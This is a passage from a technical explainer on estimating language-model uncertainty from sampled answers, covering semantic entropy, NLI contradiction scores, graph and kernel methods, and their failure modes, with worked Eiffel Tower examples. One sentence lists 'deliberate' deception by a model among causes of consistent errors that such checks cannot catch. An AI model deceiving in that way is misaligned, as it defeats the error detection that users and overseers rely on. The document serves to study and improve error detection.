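# Estimating language model uncertainty from contradiction and embedding distance between sampled answers

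## Why uncertainty is estimated from sampled text

A large language model answers a question by continuing the text, and its answer is usually fluent whether it is right or wrong. Uncertainty estimation aims to give each answer a number that rises with the risk of error, so that a person or program can handle risky answers differently. Many of the most capable models run on their makers' servers, and outside users see little besides the text of the answers. One way to estimate uncertainty from text alone is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree.

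The method is particularly well suited to mistakes called "confabulations". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 post by OATML, a machine learning group at Oxford, uses this word for answers that a model makes up for no reason. The key test is whether the answer changes when the model is asked again with fresh randomness.

Much of the early work on uncertainty estimation in deep learning dealt with image classification, where the possible outputs exclude one another. Some of its standard methods train several copies of a network and compare their predictions, which is very expensive with a large language model. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) instead drew several answers from a single off-the-shelf model and measured how much their meanings varied. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) introduced scores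 computed from the text alone. In 2024, the Oxford group behind *Semantic Uncertainty* published a text-only variant of its measure, with tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Falcon. By June 2026, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) had compared 24 text-only methods on newer models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2.

### From next tokens to a distribution over answers

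A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the question and whatever it has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, decoding, picks one token and appends it, and the cycle repeats. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, write the whole process as

y = f(P(x, θ)),

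where x is the input, θ stands for the model's parameters (the numbers that training has fixed), P(x, θ) is the series of next-token distributions, f is decoding and y is the finished text. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it.

For any question, a language model defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could write in reply. The distribution is too large to write down, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 sequences of just ten tokens. But it is easy to sample from, because each run of the model with randomness switched on produces one sample.

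Temperature controls how much randomness there is. The model first computes a raw score z for each token, and the probability of token i is then

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

with T the temperature and the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that at T = 1 three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. At T = 0.5 these become roughly 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02; at T = 2 they become 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19. As T approaches zero the likeliest token takes all the probability and every run produces the same text. Lin, Trivedi and Sun point out in *Generating with Confidence* that all their measures then give degenerate results, since there is no variation left to measure. A disagreement score thus belongs to a model at a particular temperature, and Kuhn and colleagues found that the choice of temperature can have a large effect on how well such scores work. Samples that are too alike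 carry little information, while a very high temperature makes the answers themselves worse.

An answer the model gives with probability 0.6 should appear in about three out of five samples. Rarer answers are more likely to be missed. An answer with probability 0.1 is missing from five samples 59% of the time, and from twenty samples 12% of the time. In practice, researchers use few samples. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 often suffice, OATML recommends about five, and Wang and Zhang used five at temperature 1.

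Ou and colleagues trace variation in a model's output to the input, the parameters, the token distributions and the decoding. Asking the same model the same question repeatedly varies only the random choices made in decoding, so it doesn't show whether rephrasing the question would change the answer, or whether a second model trained on similar data would agree. Some methods reword the question between samples to test whether the answer changes.

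### Why the probability of one wording misleads

A language model assigns a probability to each string of words, but many strings can express the same answer, so the probability of one string can understate the model's confidence in that answer. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The model names Paris with probability 0.9, although no single wording has a probability above 0.5.

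Entropy puts a number on the spread. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the three wordings above have an entropy of 0.94. That is exactly what a model would get that wavered between Paris, Rome and London with the same three probabilities. Adding up the two wordings that mean Paris leaves two outcomes, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. (This second figure is the semantic entropy, the entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning.)

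Sample counts can stand in for the probabilities. Five answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. Five answers split three, one and one among three meanings give 0.95, and five answers with different meanings give log 5, or 1.61.

Length also distorts the probability of a wording. An answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of 0.35, and an answer of twenty such tokens has a probability of 0.12, although the model was equally sure of every token. A common remedy is to average the log-probability over the tokens. Kuhn and colleagues note that this assumes uncertainty doesn't depend on length, which is only sometimes about right. Where the correct answer is typically short, a long reply may well be a sign of uncertainty.

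### What an outside user can see

How much of this a user can compute depends on which of three levels of access they have. At the lowest, the user gets only text. At the next, the provider also returns token probabilities, usually for the chosen tokens and a few runners-up. At the highest, the user runs the model and can read its hidden states, the vectors it computes as it processes and writes text. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) calls these levels black-box, gray-box and white-box. However, *UQLM* (2025), which describes a software package for computing uncertainty scores, applies "white-box" even to methods that need only token probabilities, as do Ou and colleagues. A "white-box" result may therefore require much less access than the name suggests.

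Some leading commercial models no longer offer the middle level of access. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* bars requests with reasoning switched on from setting a temperature or asking for token probabilities, and reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. It can be switched off in some smaller models in the family, such as GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 that changes the temperature from its default, and the same restriction applies to Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Developers can still ask these models the same question repeatedly, but they can't raise the temperature when the answers are too uniform or repeat an experiment that used a different temperature.

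Another option when only text is available is to ask the model to state its confidence. This takes little computation and yields a percentage directly. Wang and Zhang warn that a stated confidence may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's knowledge, and that it changes with the wording of the prompt. They judge that sampling is often more robust than a single self-report, but that it requires several calls to the model and depends heavily on the tool that compares the answers.

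### Two tools for comparing answers

Researchers compare answers mainly with two kinds of auxiliary model, which are much smaller than the model under test and had long been used for other purposes.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying how a premise relates to a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if they can't both be true, and neutral otherwise. For example, "Einstein was born in March 1879" entails "Einstein was born in 1879" and contradicts "Einstein was born in 1880." If the premise and hypothesis in the first pair are swapped, the label becomes neutral, because the year alone doesn't determine the month. An NLI classifier produces a probability for each label, so a user can take either the most probable label or the probabilities themselves.

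Kuhn and colleagues gave the classifier each answer joined to its question because a short answer may not be a statement by itself. They observe that "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails that Paris is the capital of France. To test the classifier, they labeled 300 generated answers by hand and counted two answers as equivalent when each entailed the other. The classifier was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% of the time on questions about a passage. Such a check can still fail because of context. OATML reports that the system once treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

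The other tool is an encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector called an embedding, typically made up of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a two-dimensional example, "Paris" might be at (3, 4), "It's Paris" at (4, 3) and "London" at (4, −3). The similarity of the first two is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and that of "Paris" and "London" is (12 − 12)/(5 × 5) = 0. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, which is 0.04 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

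Real embeddings do not separate answers perfectly. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, and no particular score indicates contradiction, so it measures how alike two texts are but not whether both could be true. Wang and Zhang caution that answers close in meaning may still differ in a crucial detail.

### Ranking answers and stating a probability

A score can be good in two different senses, and a score that is good in one may be useless in the other.

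The first is ranking, which means that wrong answers should get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right answer. Suppose two wrong answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

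Ties count as half a win, and they are common when there are few samples. When five answers are grouped by meaning, the group sizes can follow only seven patterns (all five together, four and one, three and two, and so on), so an entropy computed from those sizes can take only seven values, however many questions there are.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of correct answers. For example, about 80% of the answers given a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. If a system assigns 0.9 to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 0.6 to another 50, of which 30 are right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0 and the error is 0.05. For each answer, the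 Brier score squares the difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.36 at 0.6.

A system can easily be good at ranking answers or well calibrated without being both. If it assigns 0.51 to every right answer and 0.50 to every wrong one, it ranks them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its scores are very poor estimates of the chance of error. If it is right 70% of the time and assigns 0.7 to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated on average, but its scores can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

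An editor with time to check a tenth of the answers needs only a ranking by uncertainty, but someone weighing the cost of checks against the cost of errors needs the probability that an answer is wrong. If a check costs $1 and an uncaught error costs $20, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 5%, assuming the check catches the error. An entropy of 0.95 can't be compared with that 5% because it isn't a probability. Converting it into one requires questions with known answers, which are used to measure how often errors occur at each level of the score. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 examples for adjustments of this kind. As long as higher uncertainty always maps to lower confidence, the conversion doesn't change the ranking, and so doesn't change the AUROC. A good AUROC is therefore no evidence that answers at a threshold labeled "5% risk" have a 5% chance of being wrong.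 This matters for any gate, a rule that changes what a system does when a score crosses a threshold.

### Disagreement and the chance of error

A score can also describe either the question or a particular answer. Wang and Zhang write U(x) for uncertainty about a question x and C(x, y) for confidence in an answer y to it. Suppose that three of five sampled answers are Paris, one is Lyon and one is Marseille. The entropy over meanings is 0.95 whichever city the system finally displays, but confidence in an answer, measured as its share of the samples, is 0.6 for Paris and 0.2 for Lyon. This distinction matters because systems often generate the displayed answer in a separate run at low temperature, so a score for the question may suggest that the answer is reliable even when few of the samples support it. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that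 some researchers distinguish uncertainty from confidence, while many treat uncertainty as simply the lack of confidence.

Both quantities describe the model's distribution over answers, and neither is calculated by checking those answers against facts. They are proxies for the chance of error, and they work to the extent that a model's sampled answers vary more when it is wrong than when it is right.

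A model's sampled answers can differ even when it isn't missing any knowledge. When asked to name a French city, it might give five different cities in five samples, all correct, with the highest entropy that five samples allow. Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the question or the data (here, many good answers), from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and could be reduced with more information. A count of differing answers mixes the two. Ou and colleagues consider this distinction too crude for language models because it doesn't identify which step of generation produced the variation.

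The opposite case, in which the samples agree on a wrong answer, is worse for anyone relying on the score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, all five samples agree on each, and eight of the answers are wrong. The entropy is 0 for every question, so no threshold can separate the eight from the rest. From labeled examples, a user could learn that an entropy of 0 goes with an 8% error rate on questions of that kind, but not which answers to distrust. OATML lists several causes of such consistent errors, including training that instilled false facts or a faulty style of reasoning, training that doesn't carry over to a new setting, and "deliberate" deception by a model. It expects each to need a different remedy.

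## Scores built from entailment and contradiction

Computing an uncertainty score from natural language inference takes two steps. A classifier compares the texts, usually two at a time, and a formula combines the comparisons into a single number. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, write this as U = F(S), where S is the table of comparisons and F is the formula. They observe that published methods differ almost only in F and take the comparison step from other tasks without adapting it.

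Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, and five sampled answers give 1889, 1889, 1889, 1887 and 1899. The correct answer is 1889. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume an ideal classifier that assigns an entailment probability of 1 to two answers with the same year and a contradiction probability of 1 to two answers with different years. Real classifiers return probabilities between 0 and 1 and make mistakes.

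### Checking one answer against the samples

The most direct approach is to take the answer the user will see and measure how often the samples contradict it. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, did this for passages of several sentences. They had GPT-3 write one passage at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1, and scored each sentence of the first passage separately. Each sampled passage serves as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. The classifier computes a raw score z for each of its three labels, but the method uses only the scores for entailment (e) and contradiction (c):

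P(contradiction) = exp(z(c)) / (exp(z(e)) + exp(z(c))).

The sentence's uncertainty score is the average of this value over all the samples. For the sentence "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", the five samples give 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the score is 0.4.

Leaving out the neutral label can give an irrelevant passage a high contradiction score. Suppose one sampled passage describes the tower's height but doesn't mention the year it opened. The classifier might produce raw scores of −2 for entailment, 4 for neutral and −1 for contradiction. With all three labels, the probability of neutral is 99% and the probability of contradiction is less than 1%. Without the neutral label, the probability of contradiction rises to 73%.

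*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) lists three ways to measure whether one text is consistent with another, which differ mainly in how they treat neutral pairs. For the passage about the tower's height, the entailment probability is 0.002, the non-contradiction probability (1 minus the probability of contradiction) is 0.99, and "contrasted entailment", which leaves out the neutral label as SelfCheckGPT does, is 0.27. The same neutral pair can therefore count as disagreement, agreement or something in between, depending on the formula.

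Another version of SelfCheckGPT replaces the classifier with a language model prompted to judge whether a sampled passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. Since the question is about support, a passage that omits the opening date should get a "No", just like one that gives a different year.

Short answers can be compared in both directions. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, define the non-contradiction probability of an answer y, given m samples y(1) to y(m), as

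NCP = 1 − (1/m) Σ [p(y, y(j)) + p(y(j), y)] / 2,

where p is the classifier's probability of contradiction and the first text in the brackets is the premise. In logic, if one statement contradicts another, the reverse is also true. But a classifier reads the two texts in order and may return different probabilities when they are swapped, so the formula averages them. In the example, a displayed answer of 1889 has a non-contradiction probability of 0.6, and a displayed answer of 1887 has one of 0.2.

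A score based on contradiction counts every neutral pair as full agreement, so it can miss a lot of guessing. *Generating with Confidence* gives the example of a question asking why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating. The reference answer was close quarters and poor hygiene. The causes given in ten sampled answers included a large flock of birds, fleas, soldiers returning from battle and the start of the farming season. These explanations barely contradict one another, since a plague can have many causes, so the contradiction score indicated low uncertainty, while a score based on entailment indicated high uncertainty. Lin, Trivedi and Sun suggest that such cases explain why entailment worked better in their tests.

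*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) gives both the contradiction version of the formula and an entailment version that averages the probability of entailment in both directions. The entailment version underrates agreement when one answer is more specific than the other. For example, "May 1889" entails "1889", but not the reverse, so the pair scores only about 0.5 even though the answers are compatible.

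### Adding the model's own judgment

Comparing samples can't reveal an error that the model repeats every time. For this reason, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) proposes BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's judgment of its own answer.

The model first answers at temperature 0. It then answers five more times at temperature 1, with a modified prompt that asks it to reason step by step, which makes the samples more varied. The first part of the score, observed consistency, compares the original answer with each sample:

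o(j) = 0.8 s(j) + 0.2 r(j).

Here s(j) is the non-contradiction score, and r(j) is 1 if the two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. Chen and Mueller added the exact match because they found that NLI classifiers can be unreliable on single-word answers, which are probably rare in the classifiers' training data. The average of the five values is the observed consistency, O.

For the second part, the model answers two follow-up questions about whether its original answer was correct. Each offers a choice between "correct", "incorrect" and "not sure", worth 1, 0 and 0.5. Chen and Mueller chose this format because a request for a number from 0 to 100 nearly always produced one above 90. The average of the two replies is the self-reflection score, S, and the overall confidence is

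C = 0.7 O + 0.3 S.

O is 0.6 for an original answer of 1889. If the model outputs "correct" both times, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72. If it outputs "not sure" once and "incorrect" once, the confidence is about 0.50.

However, because of its weight, self-reflection can lower the confidence of a consistent error by at most 0.3, and only if the model recognizes the error when asked. If all five samples agree on a wrong answer and the model then calls it incorrect twice, the confidence is still 0.70, almost the same as for the correct 1889 when the model endorses it. A threshold of 0.65 would accept both answers.

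### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy treats all the samples alike, without singling out a displayed answer. Kuhn and colleagues first sort the samples into semantic clusters. The first sample forms a cluster. They then compare each later sample with one member of every existing cluster and add it to a cluster if the two answers entail each other. A sample that fits no existing cluster starts a new one.

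In the Eiffel Tower example, the second and third samples join the first sample's cluster. The fourth, 1887, doesn't match 1889 and starts a second cluster. The fifth, 1899, matches neither and starts a third. This takes five comparisons in two directions each, or 10 runs of the classifier. Comparing every pair would take 20.

The shortcut relies on transitivity, meaning that if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C. A classifier's judgments may not be transitive, so the clusters can depend on the order of the samples and on which member is chosen for comparison.

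The text-only version, which OATML calls discrete semantic entropy, estimates the probability of each cluster from its share of the samples:

H = −Σ (n(k)/m) log (n(k)/m),

where n(k) is the number of samples in cluster k. Clusters of 3, 1 and 1 give 0.95 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms).

The entropy of m samples is at most ln m, so some researchers divide by ln m to get a score between 0 and 1. In the example, the score is 0.95/ln 5 = 0.59. Bouchard and Chauhan subtract this score from 1 to get a confidence, here 0.41. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, normalize the entropy to compare scores from different numbers of samples. Division puts the scores on the same range but doesn't make them fully comparable. Ten samples split 6, 2 and 2 have the same proportions as in the example, and so the same entropy of 0.95,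 but their normalized score is 0.41 because the divisor is now ln 10. A threshold chosen for five samples may therefore be wrong for ten.

When token probabilities are available, they can replace the counts, and a cluster's probability is then the sum of the probabilities of its sampled answers. Suppose the three answers that give 1889 are worded differently and have length-adjusted probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, while 1887 has 0.2 and 1899 has 0.1. The 1889 cluster adds up to 1.2, which isn't a valid probability. A sum can exceed 1 because the length adjustment, which averages over the tokens, inflates the probabilities of long answers. OATML therefore divides each cluster's sum by the total, here 1.5, to get 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. The entropy of these values is 0.63, compared with 0.95 from counting.

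The original 2023 formula averaged −log p over the clusters, giving every cluster the same weight. For the same three probabilities, it gives 1.65, because the two unlikely answers get two thirds of the weight. "Semantic entropy" may therefore refer to quite different numbers in different papers. OATML found that counting worked about as well as its probability-weighted version. The two should converge with enough samples, though OATML's tests used only ten per question.

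### Scores from a graph of answers

Clustering forces a yes-or-no decision on every pair. *Generating with Confidence* avoids this by treating the answers as points in a graph, with a line between each pair whose weight w(i, j) is the entailment probability averaged over both directions. An answer's degree, d(i), is the sum of its weights, including a weight of 1 for its match with itself. The degree score for a question with m samples is

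U = Σ (m − d(i)) / m²,

which is the average distance between two answers, if distance is 1 minus the weight. In the example, each of the three 1889 answers has a degree of 3, and each of the other two has a degree of 1. The score is (2 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 4)/25 = 0.56. An answer's degree divided by m also serves as its confidence: 0.6 for 1889 and 0.2 for 1887 or 1899.

The eigenvalue score estimates how many different meanings there are without sorting answers into clusters. It uses a matrix called the normalized graph Laplacian,

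L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2),

where W is the table of weights, D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches certain vectors. By a standard theorem, the number of eigenvalues of L equal to zero is the number of separate pieces in the graph. The score adds up 1 − λ for every eigenvalue λ below 1. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the score is 3, the number of clusters. With real classifier outputs it can take fractional values. Lin, Trivedi and Sun show a question about the rock group of Dave Gilmore and Roger Waters whose ten answers had a score slightly above 2.

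When the entailments are clear-cut, the eigenvalue score does not depend on the sizes of the clusters. If 98 of the sampled answers were 1889, one was 1887 and one was 1899, the score would still be 3, while semantic entropy would fall from 0.95 to 0.11.

Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors of the same matrix to give each answer a position, and measures how far the answers lie from their average position. With the three eigenvectors whose eigenvalue is zero, each 1889 answer in the example is 0.37 from the center, and the other two answers are each 0.89 from it. The original formula takes the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which gives 1.41. Wang and Zhang define eccentricity as the average distance, which gives 0.58. Anyone reusing a published threshold needs to know which definition it was set for.

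Lin, Trivedi and Sun found that the three graph scores measured uncertainty about equally well. Choosing between entailment, contradiction and word overlap generally made more difference than choosing between the scores.

### Kernel and nearest-neighbor entropy

Semantic entropy also does not account for how similar different clusters are. In *Kernel Language Entropy* (2024), Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues point out that it treats "apple" and "granny smith" as just as distinct as "apple" and "house". Their method also computes an entropy, but one that reflects degrees of similarity.

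It begins with a graph of answers whose weights can include partial credit for neutral pairs. Wang and Zhang, for instance, add half the neutral probability to the entailment probability. The method then applies a heat kernel,

K = exp(−tL), with L = D − W.

The calculation is like placing a unit of heat on one answer and letting it flow along the lines of the graph for a time t, so that closely connected answers end up sharing the heat. The method rescales the resulting matrix so that its diagonal entries add up to 1, then computes its von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics that applies the usual entropy formula to a matrix's eigenvalues.

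In the example, no heat has moved at t = 0, so the method treats all five answers as different and the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. At t = 1 it is 1.17. As t grows, the three 1889 answers merge completely and the entropy approaches 0.95, the semantic entropy. In practice t can't be too large. A real classifier almost never returns exactly zero, so every pair of answers is at least weakly connected. Given enough time, the heat spreads evenly over all the answers and the score falls to zero regardless of their meaning. Nikitin and colleagues choose t either by testing on labeled questions or by checking how quickly the entropy falls on artificial graphs.

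They also prove that their method includes semantic entropy as a special case. For the example, the matrix that reproduces it has 0.2 in every cell where two 1889 answers meet, 0.2 on the diagonal for the other two answers, and zeros elsewhere. Its nonzero eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which again give an entropy of 0.95. Whether the detail that kernels add to clusters helps to find errors depends on how good the classifier's probabilities are.

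A more practical problem led Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, to another formula. Longer answers rarely entail each other in both directions, so each tends to get its own cluster. On one set of questions, they found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of a model's answers and the number of clusters. Once every sample has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy equals ln m for every question and can't rank anything. Their nearest-neighbor entropy skips the clustering:

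U = −(1/m) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(i, j)/τ).

Here f is the similarity of two answers, such as an entailment probability, and τ controls how strongly close matches dominate. An answer with close neighbors has a large inner sum and lowers the score. With τ = 1, the example scores −2.15, compared with −2.61 when all five answers agree and −1.90 when all five conflict. The scores have no meaning by themselves, but they can still rank questions.

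With a very small τ and an ideal classifier, this score is discrete semantic entropy plus a constant, so both rank questions identically. Nguyen and colleagues prove a similar result for a specially chosen f. Their formula can do better than discrete semantic entropy only when f contains useful information about partial similarity.

All these graph and kernel scores average the two directions of entailment, so they don't distinguish a more specific answer from a more general one. *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two directions separate. In its graph, the arrow from "May 1889" to "1889" has a weight near 1, because the month entails the year. The arrow back has a weight of about 0.5, because that direction is neutral and neutral counts as half. The method then measures how compactly a tree of nested groups can describe a random walk along the arrows. Answers that form a hierarchy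 get a lower score than answers without structure.

To see how much partial overlap matters, suppose one of the three 1889 samples instead says "May 1889". The table shows the effect on each score, assuming that "May 1889" fully entails "1889" and that "1889" is fully neutral toward "May 1889". Mean contradiction is computed for a displayed answer of 1889. Kernel entropy uses t = 1 and half credit for neutral, and nearest-neighbor entropy uses τ = 1.

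| Score | Five answers of 1889 | 1889 three times, 1887, 1899 | Same, but one says "May 1889" | Five different years, including 1889 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean contradiction | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Semantic entropy (counts) | 0 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| Degree | 0 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Eigenvalue | 1 | 3 | 3.3 | 5 |
| Kernel entropy | 0.16 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.61 |
| Nearest-neighbor entropy | −2.61 | −2.15 | −2.06 | −1.90 |

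Adding a month to one sample raises semantic entropy by 40%, or 24% of its full range, although the samples agree on the year as much as before. The mean contradiction doesn't change, and the other scores rise by 6% to 13% of their full range.

These scores can't recover distinctions that the classifier misses. For example, if it labels 1887 and 1899 as equally contradictory to 1889, none of the scores will reflect that the first is off by two years and the second by ten.

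### How the NLI step fails

The problem with "May 1889" occurs in real data. OATML describes a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer was 1998, and two were 1 October 1998, which was also the displayed answer. The clustering separated the year from the full date, and the system wrongly flagged the answer as a probable confabulation. OATML notes that the distinction probably didn't matter here but could matter in another context. A classifier that tests only for entailment can't determine how precise an answer needs to be.

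Invented details cause the same problem on a larger scale. In a study on routing questions between models, Pishehvar and colleagues asked a small model for the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly said Canberra but added made-up facts, such as a wrong region, a false history or fictitious statistics. A short answer can't entail these additions, so nearly every sample formed its own cluster. The normalized entropy reached its maximum of 1.0 even though almost all the samples agreed on the answer. The classifier worked correctly, but mutual entailment was the wrong test for whether two answers agree on what the user asked.

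Hoche and colleagues measured the effect of length on 1,000 pairs of correct answers, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." NLI classifiers gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29. For another 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a correct sentence and the bare reference answer, such as "Paris", the average was 0.27. Kuhn and colleagues found that their classifier was over 92% accurate against human labels, but they labeled answers that their models had generated in ordinary use. Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that differed in length or form, so their low averages show which pairs cause trouble but don't measure how often such pairs occur. Newer models may produce them more often because they tend to write longer answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B averaged 4.1 words per answer on common question sets, against 2.3 for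 the older Llama2-7B.

Joining each answer to its question, as Kuhn and colleagues did, doesn't always help. Pishehvar and colleagues used a similar template with the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" and found that it lowered the entailment probabilities even for answers with nearly identical wording. They attribute this to the classifier's training data, which contains ordinary sentences and nothing in this format. They report the problem in a bug log and don't say how large it was. Both groups used a DeBERTa-large classifier trained on MNLI, so small differences in formatting might matter a lot.

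Classifiers can also find entailment where there is none. According to *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), models trained on MNLI are known to mistake shared words for entailment. The paper gives the example of "The judge and the president advised the scientist", which doesn't entail "The scientist advised the judge", though it contains every word of the second sentence. Checking for entailment in both directions helps little, since the words overlap just as much when the sentences are swapped.

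*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that an NLI model made related mistakes, treating things people had only said or expected as facts. For instance, it gave high entailment to a statement that presented cold weather as having occurred, although in the text a man had only anticipated it. A classifier that makes the same mistake could merge "The tower was due to open in 1887" with "The tower opened in 1887".

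When a classifier wrongly separates answers that agree, the uncertainty score is too high, and a system may waste effort on a correct answer. When it wrongly merges answers that disagree, the score is too low, and a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to compare only the part of each response that answers the question. Pishehvar and colleagues reduced each response to a short answer, such as a number or the last sentence, before clustering, which puts all the Canberra answers in one cluster. They also turned off the question template by default. They acknowledge that the result is closer to counting votes for each answer than to full semantic entropy.

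Extraction, however, discards the made-up history and statistics in the Canberra answers, which were also errors and quite possibly varied from sample to sample. A low score then means only that the model is consistent about Canberra. If the system displays the full response, the user may assume the score applies to every sentence. Extraction also requires a question with a short answer, so it doesn't work for a question about why a plague was so devastating.

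*Generating with Confidence* keeps the full text of the answers but uses a looser rule for merging them. It puts two answers in the same cluster if entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions, even when neutral is the most probable label. "1889" and "May 1889" would then usually merge. But the rule isn't transitive, so if the procedure compares each new answer only with the first member of each cluster, the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. If "1889" comes first, both "May 1889" and "June 1889" can join it. If "May 1889" comes first, "June 1889" starts a cluster of its own.

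OATML replaced the classifier with a general-purpose language model, GPT-3.5. They gave it the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first answer semantically entails the second. OATML reports that the results agreed well with human raters. Such a model can take the question's subject into account, but the method needs a separate call for every comparison and still applies the strict two-way rule.

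The evidence that a language model clusters answers better is mixed. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic clusters with clusters made by people. A language model, an NLI classifier and a method based on embeddings scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect. None was best on every measure.

Hoche and colleagues instead trained a model to decide whether two answers to a question give the same fact. They drew several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B and had another language model mark each one as right or wrong. They used two right answers to the same question as an example of agreement, and a right and a wrong answer as an example of disagreement. The trained model turns each answer, together with its question, into an embedding in one run, so 20 answers take 20 runs instead of the 380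 needed to compare every pair in both directions. In their tests, replacing the usual comparison step with this model improved existing scores in 120 of 126 settings. However, the training assumes that all right answers to a question mean the same thing, which is false when the request is to name any French city.

Longer text needs a different approach, because two biographies can agree on ten facts and differ on one. Regenerating each sentence doesn't work well either. OATML found that a new sentence often covered another subject, such as the person's family instead of their profession.

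OATML's solution was to split a biography into factual claims and have a language model write questions that each claim would answer. For the claim "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889", one question might be "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" The original model then answers each question three times without seeing the biography's answer, and the system computes the semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim. A claim's score is the average entropy over its questions. OATML tested this on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, about seven claims each. With two questions per claim, a biography with seven claims would require 42 new answers, plus further calls to extract the claims, write the questions and compare the answers.

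Zhao and colleagues extract claims from one response and, without asking new questions, check which of the other sampled responses entail each claim. They then build a graph that connects each claim to the responses that support it. If three of five sampled passages about the Eiffel Tower say that it opened in 1889, that claim has three connections. A claim with many connections gets a low uncertainty score, and a claim on the periphery of the graph gets a high one.

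This approach reuses the same samples for every claim, but it again fails to distinguish omission from contradiction. A passage that leaves out the opening date has no connection to the claim, just like a passage that gives the wrong year. A true but minor detail can therefore look uncertain because the model seldom mentions it. OATML's direct questions take more computation, but they make every sample address the claim.

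## Scores built from embedding distance

Embedding-distance scores measure how widely the sampled answers are spread in an encoder's embedding space. Unlike an NLI classifier, which processes two answers together, the encoder processes each answer separately, and the resulting embeddings are then compared using only simple arithmetic.

### The average distance between two answers

Most methods divide each answer's vector by its length:

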